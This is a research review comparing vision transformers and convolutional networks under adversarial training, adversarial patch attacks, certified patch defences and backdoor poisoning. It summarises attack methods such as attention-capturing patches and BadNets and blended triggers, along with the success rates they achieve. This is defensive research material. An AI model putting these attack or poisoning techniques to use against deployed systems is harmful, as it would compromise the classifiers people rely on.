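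When the researchers applied their light recipe to other networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T did best, at 44.4%, ahead of the transformers XCiT-S12 at 41.8% and DeiT-S at 37.9%. ConvNeXt-T had failed to train at all with the standard recipe, so comparing it with DeiT-S using only that recipe would have led to the opposite conclusion, that transformers were far more robust.

Researchers still disagree about augmentation, probably because its effect depends on the rest of the training recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that strong augmentation works if adversarial training starts from a network that already classifies ordinary images well. With that starting point, augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's score from 41.6% to 46.5%. ViT-S gained nothing from it in 50 epochs, but extending training to 300 epochs raised its score from 39.2% to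 44.0%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which presents the ARES-Bench benchmark, reports that Mixup raised Swin-S's score by about five points.

Training both families with the same recipe is therefore not necessarily fair. Tuning each network separately avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how much effort went into tuning each one. The table shows how much training alone has changed the results for one architecture, the small ViT with 16-pixel patches (DeiT-S). The teams tested on different numbers of images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

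| Training of the small ViT | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: random initial weights, cropping only, 50 epochs | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues: standard DeiT recipe | 66.3% | 32.7% |
| Bai and colleagues: gradually stronger augmentation | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues: light recipe | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| Liu and colleagues: ARES-Bench | 70.7% | 43.7% |
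| Singh and colleagues: pre-trained weights, strong augmentation, 300 epochs | 69.2% | 44.0% |

The number of PGD steps in training matters much less. In a 50-epoch test by Singh and colleagues, going from one step to two raised a ConvNeXt-T variant from 46.4% to 47.5%.

### Attacks that were not part of the training

A network can also learn to resist one kind of perturbation and remain vulnerable to another. Training at 4/255 limits the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 limit of 75, an attacker can move 75 of the photograph's 150,528 values across their full range and leave the rest unchanged, which is a more concentrated change than any included in training.

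Singh and colleagues tested networks from earlier papers with these attacks, including the two from Bai's comparison:

| Network, trained at 4/255 | Largest change 4/255 | ℓ2 limit of 2 | ℓ1 limit of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU (Bai and colleagues) | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |

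Bai's two networks are nearly equally robust to the attack they were trained on, but DeiT-S is far more robust to the other two attacks. The conclusion that the families are equally robust therefore holds only for the perturbations used in training. ConvNeXt-T does just as well as DeiT-S without attention, so attention is not needed for the advantage. Both cut the image into non-overlapping patches and use layer normalisation, and either feature might help. Training also matters, because another team's ViT-S scored only 32.2% and 10.5% on the two attacks not used in training.

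### Replacing the patch embedding with convolutions

Singh and colleagues added convolutional bias to the first step of a ViT by replacing the linear patch embedding with a convolutional stem. The stem has four convolutions with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2, each followed by normalisation and a GELU. It produces the same 14 by 14 grid of tokens, but each token now draws on an area of 31 by 31 pixels that overlaps its neighbours' areas. Within that area, the stem combines nearby pixels first and applies the same small filters at every position. The change adds 3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 8% to its computation, and leaves the attention layers unchanged.

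The experiment also included Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the layout of a ViT (16-pixel patches and a grid of constant size) but uses convolutions instead of attention. ConvNeXt-T normally starts from 4-pixel patches, so its stem had only two convolutions. All six networks in the table had 300 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255.

| Network | First step | Largest change 4/255 | ℓ2 limit of 2 | ℓ1 limit of 75 |
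|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patches | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutions | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patches | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutions | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutions | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

Adding a convolutional stem, a small amount of convolutional bias, raised ViT-S's accuracy by four points against the attack used in training and by about twelve against the other two. In undefended networks, however, Shao and colleagues had found that a convolutional first stage brought back a convolutional network's weakness to high-frequency perturbations. Whether this kind of bias helps or harms robustness evidently depends on how the network is trained.

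This table also provides the cleanest test of attention itself, because ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S have nearly the same size and layout. They score 44.0% and 44.2% with ordinary patches, and ViT-S is ahead by about two points with the convolutional stem. When both use patches, ConvNeXt-T beats ViT-S by more than four points. That lead seems to come mostly from ConvNeXt-T's smaller patches and shrinking grid rather than from its convolutions, because Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has convolutions too and is no better than ViT-S. ConvNeXt-T is also about 30% larger than the other two models, which may account for some of its lead.

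It is less certain that locality explains the stem's benefit. A stem also adds depth and activation functions, and earlier work found that it makes ordinary training more stable. The networks with stems also had an extra round of ordinary training before adversarial training, because no published weights existed for them. That extra round cannot explain the whole benefit, since the stem still raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 34.4% when both versions of ViT-S started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs.

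Variations on the stem suggest that its effect on robustness to the training attack is separate from its effect on robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In ViT-S, a stem of two 7 by 7 convolutions with a stride of 4 added only about one point against the training attack, compared with four for the usual stem, but both added nearly nine points under the ℓ2 limit. In ConvNeXt-T, making the input patches overlap did almost nothing under the ℓ2 limit, while two 3 by 3 convolutions added almost ten points. Singh's team leaves open why the gains on unfamiliar attacks are so large.

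The stem's benefit is less consistent in larger networks. After 50 epochs, it raised ViT-B from 50.0% to 52.6% against the training attack, but lowered its score under the ℓ1 limit from 33.1% to 31.2%. ConvNeXt-B gained nothing from it against the training attack. With longer training and a stem in both networks, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% against the training attack and ViT-B reached 54.7%. Under the ℓ2 limit, ViT-B led by 56.3% to 49.1%. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is a clear winner.

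### The current ranking on ImageNet

RobustBench is the standard public ranking of robust networks. It tests every entry with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network, in case AutoAttack overestimates that network's robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 21 robust ImageNet networks, all tested on the same 1,000 images. Seventeen of them came from the RobustBench leaderboard as of February 2025.

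Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their four main networks scored 62.3% (Swin-L), 60.1% (ConvNeXt-L), 49.7% (ViT-B/16) and 42.2% (ResNet-101). This ranking can mislead because the networks differ in size and training. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have about 197 million parameters each, ViT-B/16 has 87 million and ResNet-101 has 45 million. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the others. Only the comparison between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L is close to fair.

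The next table groups networks by size and gives each architecture's best score from either Reznik and colleagues' study or ARES-Bench. Both use the same sample of images. An asterisk marks a convolutional stem.

| Parameters | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–29 million | 50.1%* | – | 49.5%* |
| About 50 million | 54.3% | 55.6% | – |
| 87–89 million | 58.5%* | 57.7% | 56.0%* |
| 197–198 million | 60.5%* | 62.3% | – |

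At equal size, the best convolutional network and the best transformer are within two points of each other, and the leader changes from row to row. A single score near 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these gaps are too small to show which is better. The six Swin-B networks in the two studies range from 38.8% to 57.7%, so how a team trained its network clearly mattered more than whether it chose Swin or ConvNeXt.

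The leaderboard networks also differ in pre-training, but extra pre-training data probably explains little of the ranking. Liu and colleagues started one Swin-B from random weights and another from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. After adversarial training, the two networks scored 57.3% and 57.4%. Singh's team and Mo's team also found no benefit from ImageNet-21k over ordinary ImageNet pre-training.

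Older ResNets still trail modern networks of both families. In ARES-Bench, ResNet-152 scored 46.7% and the somewhat smaller ConvNeXt-S scored 54.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement less to self-attention than to modern design features, such as patches at the input, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. ConvNeXt's strong results support this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not test the features one at a time. Singh found that replacing patches with convolutions usually improved robustness, which counts against patches as a cause.

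ARES-Bench also offers a possible reason why the two families end up so close. When the team removed high frequencies from clean images, adversarially trained ResNets and transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than normally trained ones. Adversarial training seems to make both families rely more on low frequencies. Undefended convolutional networks are especially sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, so this shift should remove part of the difference between the families.

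### A theory of adversarial training in transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) provides the first theoretical analysis of how adversarial training changes attention in a simplified ViT. It proves that an adversarially trained transformer can overfit benignly, meaning that it fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still makes few errors on new data. It also proves that stronger perturbations can stop attention from learning.

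The theory represents an image as M patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch contains the signal, which is μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. All other patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ. The network is

f(X) = (1/M) Σ_l softmax(x_l W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V w

where x_l is patch l, X is the matrix of all patches, and w is a fixed vector that turns the result into a score. Training changes only the query, key and value matrices. The attacker can move every patch by a distance of up to τ.

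The results depend on the number of training images, N, and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). The main theorem distinguishes two cases:

- If τ is at most about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the length of the queries and keys, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. This requires N · SNR² to exceed a constant.
- If τ is larger but still below a constant multiple of ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned. Every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It then needs about M times as many training steps, and N · SNR² must exceed a constant divided by the target training loss.

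In both cases, the training loss under attack falls to its target, and with high probability

robust test error ≤ exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. The bound grows as τ approaches ‖μ‖. A second theorem shows that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖, since the attacker can then erase the signal. A short calculation gives a stricter limit. The midpoint between μ₊ and μ₋ is only ‖μ‖/√2 from each, so at τ ≈ 0.71‖μ‖ an attacker can already make the two classes identical and force an error of at least 50%. The theorem's guarantee can therefore hold only for perturbations smaller than that.

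In experiments with synthetic data, the researchers used up to 22 training examples of 16 patches each. Networks changed from inaccurate to accurate roughly where N · SNR² passed a constant, as the theorem predicts. The researchers saw a similar pattern on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet after adding noise to the images. They also tested a full ViT-Base.

The theorem's assumptions are far from ImageNet training. They require d to grow at least as fast as N² · d_h. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, so N² is above 10¹², while d is 768 for a ViT-Base patch. The theory also treats the number of patches as constant and leaves out position embeddings, shortcut connections and normalisation. Its images have no spatial structure beyond the division into patches, so locality and translation equivariance play no part.

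The theory also does not rank the two families. The paper reports a shorter training time than an earlier analysis of convolutional networks, but the two analyses make different assumptions, and upper bounds on error do not show which network would do better. The most useful idea for the comparison is that adversarial training might reduce attention to plain averaging. If that happened in full-sized networks, it would help explain why ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S scored almost the same with ordinary patches. To test this, researchers would need to measure the attention weights of robust ImageNet transformers as ε increases.

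## Attacks confined to a few image patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can rewrite one small region of the image but nothing else. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(f(F(x, p, ℓ)), y) over p, with every value in p between 0 and 1

where F pastes the patch p over the image x at location ℓ and f is the network. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image. If it lines up with a ViT's grid, it replaces exactly one of the 196 input patches.

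A patch attack can give the attacker complete control of one token. This makes it a more direct test of whether attention dilutes or amplifies a disturbance than a faint change to the whole image.

### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested both predictions on the same networks. They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and the smaller DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18, and trained the ResNets with the same recipe as the DeiTs. Their results therefore cannot be due to differences in augmentation, which explained the transformer's lead in Bai and colleagues' patch test.

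In one experiment they applied 15 types of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches. In the other they computed adversarial patches aligned with the grid. The table gives the fooling rate. Of the images that both networks in a pair classified correctly before the change, this is the share that a network got wrong after it.

| Altered patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
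|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

Each prediction holds for one kind of disturbance. The transformers withstood accidental damage better than the convolutional networks, even when it covered half the image, but a single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-S twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50.

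Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. They estimated how much each patch contributed to DeiT's answer by combining the attention weights of all layers. Naturally corrupted patches on the main object received less attention than before, while adversarial patches drew attention away from the object. ResNets have no attention weights, so to compare the two models the team measured how much of the gradient fell inside the adversarial patch. The average was 1.98% in DeiT-S and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so its share of the gradient was about four times its share of the area in DeiT-S and slightly less than its share of the area in ResNet-50. But most of DeiT's gradient lay outside the patch, so this measurement alone is weak evidence that the patch dominated the model's answer.

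Tests on other architectures are more convincing. One adversarial patch fooled MLP-Mixer 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. This model mixes patches globally but without attention. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was also as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell in between. The weakness therefore seems to require mixing patches across the whole image with weights that depend on the image. Shao and colleagues, however, had found Mixer far more robust than Swin to faint perturbations of the whole image.

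The team also divided the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax, which makes it harder for one token to dominate. In the earlier softmax example, the token with a logit of 8 received 94% of the weight, but with T = 2 it would receive 22%. This change made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches with little loss of clean accuracy, but barely helped Swin.

### How one patch captures attention

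To draw attention from the whole image, a token's key has to match most of the queries at once. This is easier when the queries point in similar directions, which Lovisotto and colleagues show they often do. In the attention heads they examined, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away, so an attacker who moves a single key towards the query cluster increases its match with nearly all the queries.

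In a simulation with random tokens, the attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. For example, in the first layer of a ViT-B, the largest singular value of W_Q W_Kᵀ (the most it can stretch a vector) was 0.8 before training and 61 after.

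Standard attacks mostly fail to exploit this weakness. In the early and middle layers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the attack optimizes the patch almost as if the weights were fixed. When Lovisotto's team explicitly optimized the patch to draw attention, ViT-B's robust accuracy fell from 13.5% to 2.6%. The next table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of their gradient attacks, all of which used a 16 by 16 pixel patch aligned with the grid.

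| Network | No attack | Patch in the corner | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% |

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, so training accounts for the difference of about 12 points between them. Larger images also help the transformer, because the patch then replaces one token of 576 and covers 0.17% of the picture. The last row is therefore not a fair comparison with ResNet-50, whose patch covered three times as large a share of the image.

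The location of the attacked patch mattered much more for ResNet-50 than for the transformers. Gu and colleagues also found this, and tested whether it was because objects in ImageNet are usually near the centre. Attacks on central patches still fooled the ResNet more often than attacks elsewhere, even when the main object was in a corner. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units, whereas every patch in a ViT can interact equally with every other.

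The most direct evidence that drawing attention to a patch can itself cause errors comes from DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes a convolutional network's feature map. Lovisotto's team designed a patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, without regard to the detector's output. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, but it reduced one DETR model's mean average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) from 54.4 to 2.1. The score excluded objects that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing detections elsewhere in the image. A DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone was affected much less, with its score falling from 53.0 to 29.5.

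### Number, density and strength

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared published DeiT and ResNet models using an attack that chooses which patches to alter. With one patch altered, robust accuracy was 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were nearly equal, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152, although a version of the attack that also targeted attention reduced DeiT-B to 19.0%. With two patches altered, the ResNet was more accurate in both pairs. With four, no network scored above about 1%, so the difference between DeiTs and ResNets is clearest for one or two patches.

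Fu and colleagues then fixed the number of altered pixels at 0.5% of the image, or about 250, and spread them over more and more patches. The ranking reversed:

| Patches sharing the 250 pixels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

When all the altered pixels are in one patch, the attacker controls nearly everything about that patch's token. When they are spread over the whole image, each patch contains little more than one on average, and the attack is closer to the faint perturbations that ViTs withstand better. When only 25 pixels were altered, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 even with all 25 in one patch.

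The strength of the change had a similar effect. When each value in a single patch could move by at most 8/255, DeiT-S scored 66.8% and ResNet-50 scored 51.2%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 scored higher, with 24.6% compared with 14.5% for DeiT-S.

For weak patches, Gu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Fu's team, who found DeiT-Ti more robust than ResNet-18 at a limit of 8/255. At the same limit, one patch in Gu's study fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. The two teams chose patch positions differently, but training is a likelier explanation, because Gu's ResNets were trained with DeiT's recipe and Fu's with the usual ResNet recipe. The transformers' advantage against weak patches in Fu's study may therefore come partly from their training. Both studies found transformers less robust than ResNets against full-strength patches.

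Adversarial training against whole-image perturbations of up to 4/255 helped both families only modestly. In Fu's tests, it raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.0% to 22.5% and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%. With two patches, ResNet-18 was still more accurate, at 11.6% compared with 6.3% for DeiT-Ti.

### Alignment with the patch grid

An attacker who doesn't align the adversarial patch with the input grid usually controls only parts of several input patches. When Gu and colleagues placed adversarial patches at random positions, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. DeiT-S was still more vulnerable than ResNet-50, so alignment explains only part of the difference between them.

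Lovisotto's team shrank the patch inside a single grid square to reduce the attacker's control over one token. ViT-B's robust accuracy was 0.1% when the patch filled the 16 by 16 square, 22.3% with a 10 by 10 patch, and 50.1% with an 8 by 8 patch, which covers a quarter of the square.

To test whether a finished patch still works after it is moved, Gu and colleagues computed patches for one position and then shifted them without further adjustment. After a horizontal or vertical shift of one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-Ti on about 2% of images. After a shift of 16 pixels, which realigned them with the grid, they fooled it on about 29%. The rates for DeiT-S were lower, at about 0.3% and 8%. The embedding matrix is the same for every grid square, so a patch that moves by a whole square produces the same token as before, apart from the position embedding. A shift of one pixel pairs each pixel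 with a different weight and pushes one edge of the pattern into the neighbouring token.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes precise alignment as a requirement that sets ViTs apart from convolutional networks, and aims to remove that requirement. In Gu's experiment, however, patches made for the ResNets were just as fragile, with a fooling rate below 1% after every shift, including shifts of 16 and 32 pixels. Unlike those patches, a patch made for a ViT can keep some of its effect when it moves by a whole number of grid squares.

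### A certified defence that drops tokens

A ViT can also leave tokens out entirely, and this makes it well suited to one kind of defence. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used a voting method from earlier work by Levine and Feizi that guarantees some predictions against every possible patch of a given size:

1. Keep a vertical strip of the image b pixels wide and black out everything else. On a 224-pixel image the strip can start at any of 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge, which gives 224 versions of the image.
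2. Classify each version separately. The class with the most votes is the prediction.
3. Count how many strips a patch m pixels wide could touch. The most is Δ = m + b − 1. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, Δ = 50. The other 174 strips contain none of the attacker's pixels, so their votes cannot change.
4. Assume the worst about the strips the patch touches. Each could switch its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The prediction is safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ, here 100.

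Suppose 170 strips vote "dog", 40 vote "cat" and 14 vote for other classes. If the attacker turns 50 dog votes into cat votes, dog still wins by 120 to 90, so the prediction is certified. With 150 votes for dog and 60 for cat, the same switch would let cat win by 110 to 100, so the prediction is not certified. The certificate holds however the attacker designs the patch. Attention capture cannot defeat it, because the network processes each strip separately and a patch cannot affect the votes of strips that don't overlap it.

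How many images can be certified depends on how well the network recognises an object from a narrow strip. A ResNet has to process the black area along with the strip. A ViT can add the position embeddings, discard every token whose patch is completely black, and run attention on the rest. A 19-pixel strip touches at most three of the grid's 14 columns, so at most 42 of the 196 patch tokens remain. Salman and colleagues trained both kinds of network on such strips and tested them on ImageNet. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images with a correct prediction that no 32 by 32 patch can change.

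| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

ViT-S certified 13 percentage points more images than ResNet-50 and was more than ten times as fast. With only every tenth strip, ViT-B took about five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50 doing a single pass, which took 0.67 seconds. The ViTs are faster because they drop tokens. Their accuracy advantage is harder to attribute to architecture, because they started from DeiT weights, and DeiT's recipe already includes images with missing or replaced regions.

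The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy on clean images, of which an undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% correctly. Even the best defended network leaves most images without a certificate. Several patches at once would defeat this version of the method. Four patches 22 pixels wide, each covering about 1% of the image, could touch 160 strips if they were far enough apart. A safe lead would then have to exceed 320 votes, but there are only 224. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) addresses that case with a ViT that filters out suspicious regions. The network kept 46.3% accuracy under four such patches, but this figure comes from a particular attack and is not a guarantee.

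### Patch robustness in newer models

ViTs are still the preferred base models for certified defences that rely on voting. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses a ViT because it gives the best results for such methods, and *MRCert* (2026) also uses one. For certified detection, which guarantees a warning if a patch changes the answer, the better architecture depends on the method. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), three detection methods had a certified accuracy of 64.9% with a ViT and 55.9% with a ResNet against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. Two others did better with the ResNet, scoring 57.8% compared with 45.5% for the ViT, and 73.6% compared with 70.1%.

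In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten ready-made adversarial patches, optimised against three convolutional networks, onto ImageNet images. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-T. This seems to contradict the finding that ViTs are more vulnerable to adversarial patches, but the experiment mainly measures how well patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Kumar and Agarwal suggest that global attention makes transformers more robust. However, Swin-T, which uses local attention, did just as well as ViT-B/16.

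Research on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, supports this reading. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch made for one model had almost no effect on the others. Patches made for convolutional networks mainly changed the labels near the patch, as expected from local processing. *OmniPatch* (2026) used a ViT and a convolutional network together to make one patch that works on both. As with faint perturbations, a ViT's resistance to patches made on convolutional networks gives little protection against an attacker who also has a ViT.

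Pre-training has a large effect too. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned several ViT-B/16 models to recognise whether an image showed a person, and optimised patches for each. These patches were far larger than one token, covering 30% to 60% of the image. They hid the person in 40% of cases when the model had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and in nearly 100% when it had been pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels. The experiment included no convolutional classifier, so it can't show whether ViTs are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but it does show that the patch grid and global attention alone do not determine how vulnerable a ViT is.

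Attention capture still occurs in current systems. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A physical patch in the scene drew the model's attention throughout a task, and fine-tuning moved attention back to the relevant objects and reduced the failure rate. Some newer object detectors use deformable attention, in which each query looks at only a few sampled locations. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that this violates the central assumption of the original attacks, that one token can draw attention from all the others, though later attacks can redirect the sampling.

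## Whether backdoors succeed more often in vision transformers

A backdoor attacker teaches a network a trigger during training, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a network that is already trained, so a transformer's weakness against adversarial patches does not show how easily it learns a backdoor. With plenty of poisoned images, both transformers and convolutional networks learn almost any trigger. Their attack success rates differ when the poisoned images are few, the trigger is faint or training is short, but the more vulnerable family is not always the same.

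### Success rates near 100%

Doan and colleagues compared two transformers with three convolutional networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They added a trigger to fewer than 10% of the training images, changed those images' labels to the attacker's class, and fine-tuned the networks on the resulting data. The table shows the attack success rate for a BadNets patch and for WaNet's slight warping of the whole image. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

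| Trigger and dataset | ViT | DeiT | BiT | ResNet-18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.5% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 88.6% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 99.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| WaNet, TinyImageNet | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

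Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and perhaps slightly more vulnerable to patch triggers. Most of the evidence for that slight difference comes from comparisons with VGG11, which was also the least accurate network on clean images. BiT is a better match for the transformers. Averaged over the three datasets, the BadNets patch succeeded 1.4 percentage points more often in ViT than in BiT, and about equally often in DeiT and BiT.

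Gaps this small are weak evidence of a difference between architectures, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Once every network has learned the trigger from that many examples, the success rate no longer shows which network learned it most easily. Researchers have to make the attack harder to see a difference between architectures.

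### Patch triggers and whole-image triggers

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023), made it harder by cutting the training short. They took published DeiT and ResNet models, poisoned 10% of ImageNet, and fine-tuned each model for a single epoch at a low learning rate. Their patch triggers were white squares. Their whole-image trigger was a cartoon picture t blended into the photograph x:

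x′ = (1 − α)x + αt

In training, the blending weight α was 0.02 or 0.04, so blending changed each colour value by at most about 5 or 10 of its 255 steps. At test time α was 0.2, which made the trigger five or ten times as strong as in training.

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, patch-aligned | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 24-pixel square, same corner | 92.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
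| 32-pixel square, covering four patches | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 16-pixel square, 8 pixels off the grid | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Blended, α = 0.02 in training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Blended, α = 0.04 in training | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

A square trigger aligned with the input patches succeeded two to five percentage points more often in the DeiTs than in the ResNets of similar size. The advantage disappeared when the trigger was moved eight pixels down and eight to the right, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches. The success rate fell in both DeiTs and rose slightly in both ResNets.

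Yuan and colleagues attribute this to self-attention. In DeiT-Ti's attention maps, the patch-aligned square drew much more attention to its location, while the off-grid square and the blended picture did not. But the off-grid square still succeeded more than 90% of the time, so a trigger evidently can work without drawing attention. A simpler explanation for the few percentage points that alignment adds is the patch embedding. A white square that fills an input patch produces the same token in every photograph, apart from its position embedding, which should make it easier to learn in one epoch. An off-grid square produces four tokens that each mix the trigger with part of the photograph.

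The faint blended trigger reverses the ranking by a far wider margin. This reversal fits the results for adversarial examples, where ViTs withstood very small changes to the whole image better than ResNets did. However, learning the trigger lowered the ResNets' clean accuracy, from 69.1% to 58.7% in ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 69.2% in ResNet-50, while the DeiTs lost less than one point. The ResNets may have only partly distinguished poisoned images from clean ones, and so assigned some clean images to the attacker's class.

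Doubling the trigger's strength, α, removed most of the DeiTs' resistance, raising attack success rates from about 21% to more than 90%. The networks were trained for one epoch at one learning rate, so the results also reflect how fast each network learns a trigger, and the same learning rate may not suit both families. With more training, the DeiTs might have learned the fainter trigger too.

A second team, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), found the same ordering on ImageNet in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*. They fine-tuned published models with 2% of the images poisoned for BadNets and 1% for a blended trigger. The BadNets patch succeeded in 95.5% of cases in DeiT-Ti and 75.9% in ResNet-18. The blended trigger succeeded in 92.2% of cases in DeiT-Ti and 98.6% in ResNet-18.

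The pattern does not hold everywhere. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and also measured how well attacks work on undefended networks. Their figures are averages, and their experiments used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

| Dataset and attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
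| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 99.3% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 49.6% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 45.3% | 47.9% | 34.2% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Narcissus | 82.4% | 84.0% | 61.3% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 79.8% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
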